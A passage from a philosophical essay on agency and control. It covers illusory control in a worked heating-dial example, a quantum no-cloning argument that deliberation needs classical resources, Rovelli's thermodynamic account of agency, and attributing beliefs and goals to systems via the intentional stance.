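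Herrmann can fairly limit his project this way, but the limit matters to anyone who hopes to build an account of blame on his work. On his account, a guide who is certain that he will leave a slow client on the pass and catch the last cable car does not control whether he leaves, just like the guide who would never abandon a client. No court would accept this as a defence. Herrmann could point to an earlier time when the guide was undecided, but a sufficiently callous guide may never have been undecided. To judge him, we need to know whether he understood the danger to his client and whether a good reason could have persuaded him to stay, and we can't learn either from his certainty that he would leave.

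### Thinking one is in control

An agent can meet Herrmann's conditions and still be wrong about what she controls, like the hiker who didn't know that snow had jammed the door. Suppose the hut has a heating dial. A guest's credence that the night will be cold is 0.2. The warden puts up a notice before half the cold nights and at no other time. The guest turns the dial up if she sees a notice and otherwise leaves it down. A warm room is worth 10 to her on a cold night and −10 on a mild one, and a cool room is worth the reverse. Her credence that the dial works is 0.99. If it works, the room's temperature matches the setting 95% of the time. If it doesn't, the room is as likely to be warm as cool.

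| | Given the evidence | Given that she learns it | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm room, cold night | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Cool room, no notice | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The evidence in the second row is the empty proposition, which she learns when there is no notice. She passes the weak test, so she sees herself as having partial control over the temperature, although there is no wire behind the dial. The room matches her wishes half the time, so Shepherd's success rate is 0.5, which may look like moderate control. We have to compare that rate with how often the room would have matched her wishes if she had left the dial alone.

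She can discover her mistake. If the room follows the dial on only five of her first ten nights, Bayes's rule lowers her credence that it works from 0.99 to about 0.02. She still passes the weak test, but the increase in the first row shrinks from 0.45 to 0.01. If she had been certain that the dial worked, an austere model would have contained no other hypothesis, and she would have attributed ten bad nights to chance.

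Real people also make mistakes about what they control. Ellen Langer reported in *The Illusion of Control* (1975) that people who had picked their own lottery tickets asked far more money to sell them than people who had not. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, cite experiments by Kulakova and colleagues in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had alternative actions with distinct outcomes. This fits Herrmann's emphasis on learning which alternative is better, though experiments on a feeling can't confirm a condition on credences.

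### What deliberation requires of a physical system

Adlam and colleagues mainly ask what a system needs in order to deliberate at all. They require it to build a model of the world, use the model to evaluate the consequences of different actions, and be able to perform the best one reliably. To compare crossing with staying, the hiker has to use the same information about the weather twice, imagining the morning once for each choice. In effect she needs two copies of that information, though ordinary records are so easy to copy that nobody counts copying as a step.

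A purely quantum system, one that keeps its quantum behaviour because its surroundings do not disturb it, cannot take this step in general. Suppose a device correctly copies each of two states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩. Quantum evolution is linear, so if we feed in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, the device must produce

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

Two real copies would be

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

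These agree only if α or β is 0. The system can make imperfect copies, but they get worse as it considers more actions. On a scale where a perfect copy scores 1 and a random guess averages 1/2, the best method scores 5/6 for two copies and approaches 2/3 as the number of copies grows. Even an unlimited supply of perfect copies would not be enough, because linearity also stops the system from always carrying out whichever action did best. The difficulty disappears if the environment is in one of a set of distinguishable states, as ordinary objects in effect are, and the system knows that set in advance. Adlam and colleagues conclude that agency needs classical resources.

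The result depends on what we count as deliberation. A table listing the best response to every input would need no copying, and the objection that no table could cover a complicated environment is a practical one. Still, Herrmann deliberately ignores practical limits, and a complete theory would have to explain how matter can carry out the reasoning he describes. It would also have to explain what makes actions available to the agent, whereas Adlam and colleagues give their agent a fixed set of actions from the start.

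Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, asks why agents affect the future and not the past when the elementary laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time. He treats agency as a feature of incomplete descriptions. A hand pushing a piston and a wind blowing down a mountain are equally agents with respect to the gas they compress, because we are ignoring what moved them.

Rovelli's model of choice is a hot body that occasionally touches a colder world made of N parts. Heat passes to one of the parts, which for a while has more energy than the rest. Any of the N parts could have received the heat, and afterwards we can see which one did, so the event has produced log₂ N bits of information. Rovelli argues that producing this information requires an increase in entropy. Choice therefore requires a difference in temperature, and the direction in which entropy increases gives agency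 its direction in time.

The tracking conditions have no direction in time, which is why they gave the hiker control over a sealed note from yesterday. But the hot body in Rovelli's account has no beliefs or desires, and a hot stone dropped into snow could play its part. He also makes an exception for systems whose rules and goals determine what they do, such as a chess computer, and says that the choice itself produces no entropy in those cases. Herrmann's hiker is such a system once her evidence has made her certain what to do, so the physical limit seems to apply least to the agent that decision theory describes.

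### Attributing beliefs and goals from outside

Herrmann starts with an agent's credences and desires, so to apply his account to an animal or a robot, we would first have to find out what its credences and desires are. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study how far we can infer these from behaviour. They build on Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which an observer explains a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.

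McGregor and colleagues imagine an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs. The observer attributes to the system an imagined environment and a goal. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour would give it the best possible chance of reaching the goal at least once in that environment. Every system has at least one permissible attribution. Any deterministic system even has one that makes its behaviour the only optimal behaviour, because the observer can suppose it believes that any departure would make the goal permanently unreachable. A hiker who stays when the warden warns her and crosses otherwise may dislike storms, or like obeying the warden, or believe that any other response would ruin her. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the last sort of explanation is often useful, but their framework provides no way to rank it below the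 others.

Different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same behaviour. In one example, a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step and moving to place X. Otherwise it fails and moves to place Y. It can't tell which place it is in. Another success would require action A in X and action B in Y. The system needs to succeed only once, so it should do B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. An observer can explain this behaviour by saying that the system thinks it is probably in X but no longer cares what happens there, or that it is certain it is in Y. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory also allows several representations of one agent, but a simple formula connects them all, whereas the attributions here can differ in almost every respect.

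Herrmann's conditions require credences about the system's own actions, which these attributions do not contain. The imagined environment takes the system's actions as inputs and gives probabilities for what follows each of them, but none for the actions themselves. The models that Spohn recommends also leave out probabilities for actions. Even if an observer had settled on the best attribution for a robot, he would still have to find out what the robot expected itself to do before he could test whether the robot saw anything as up to it.
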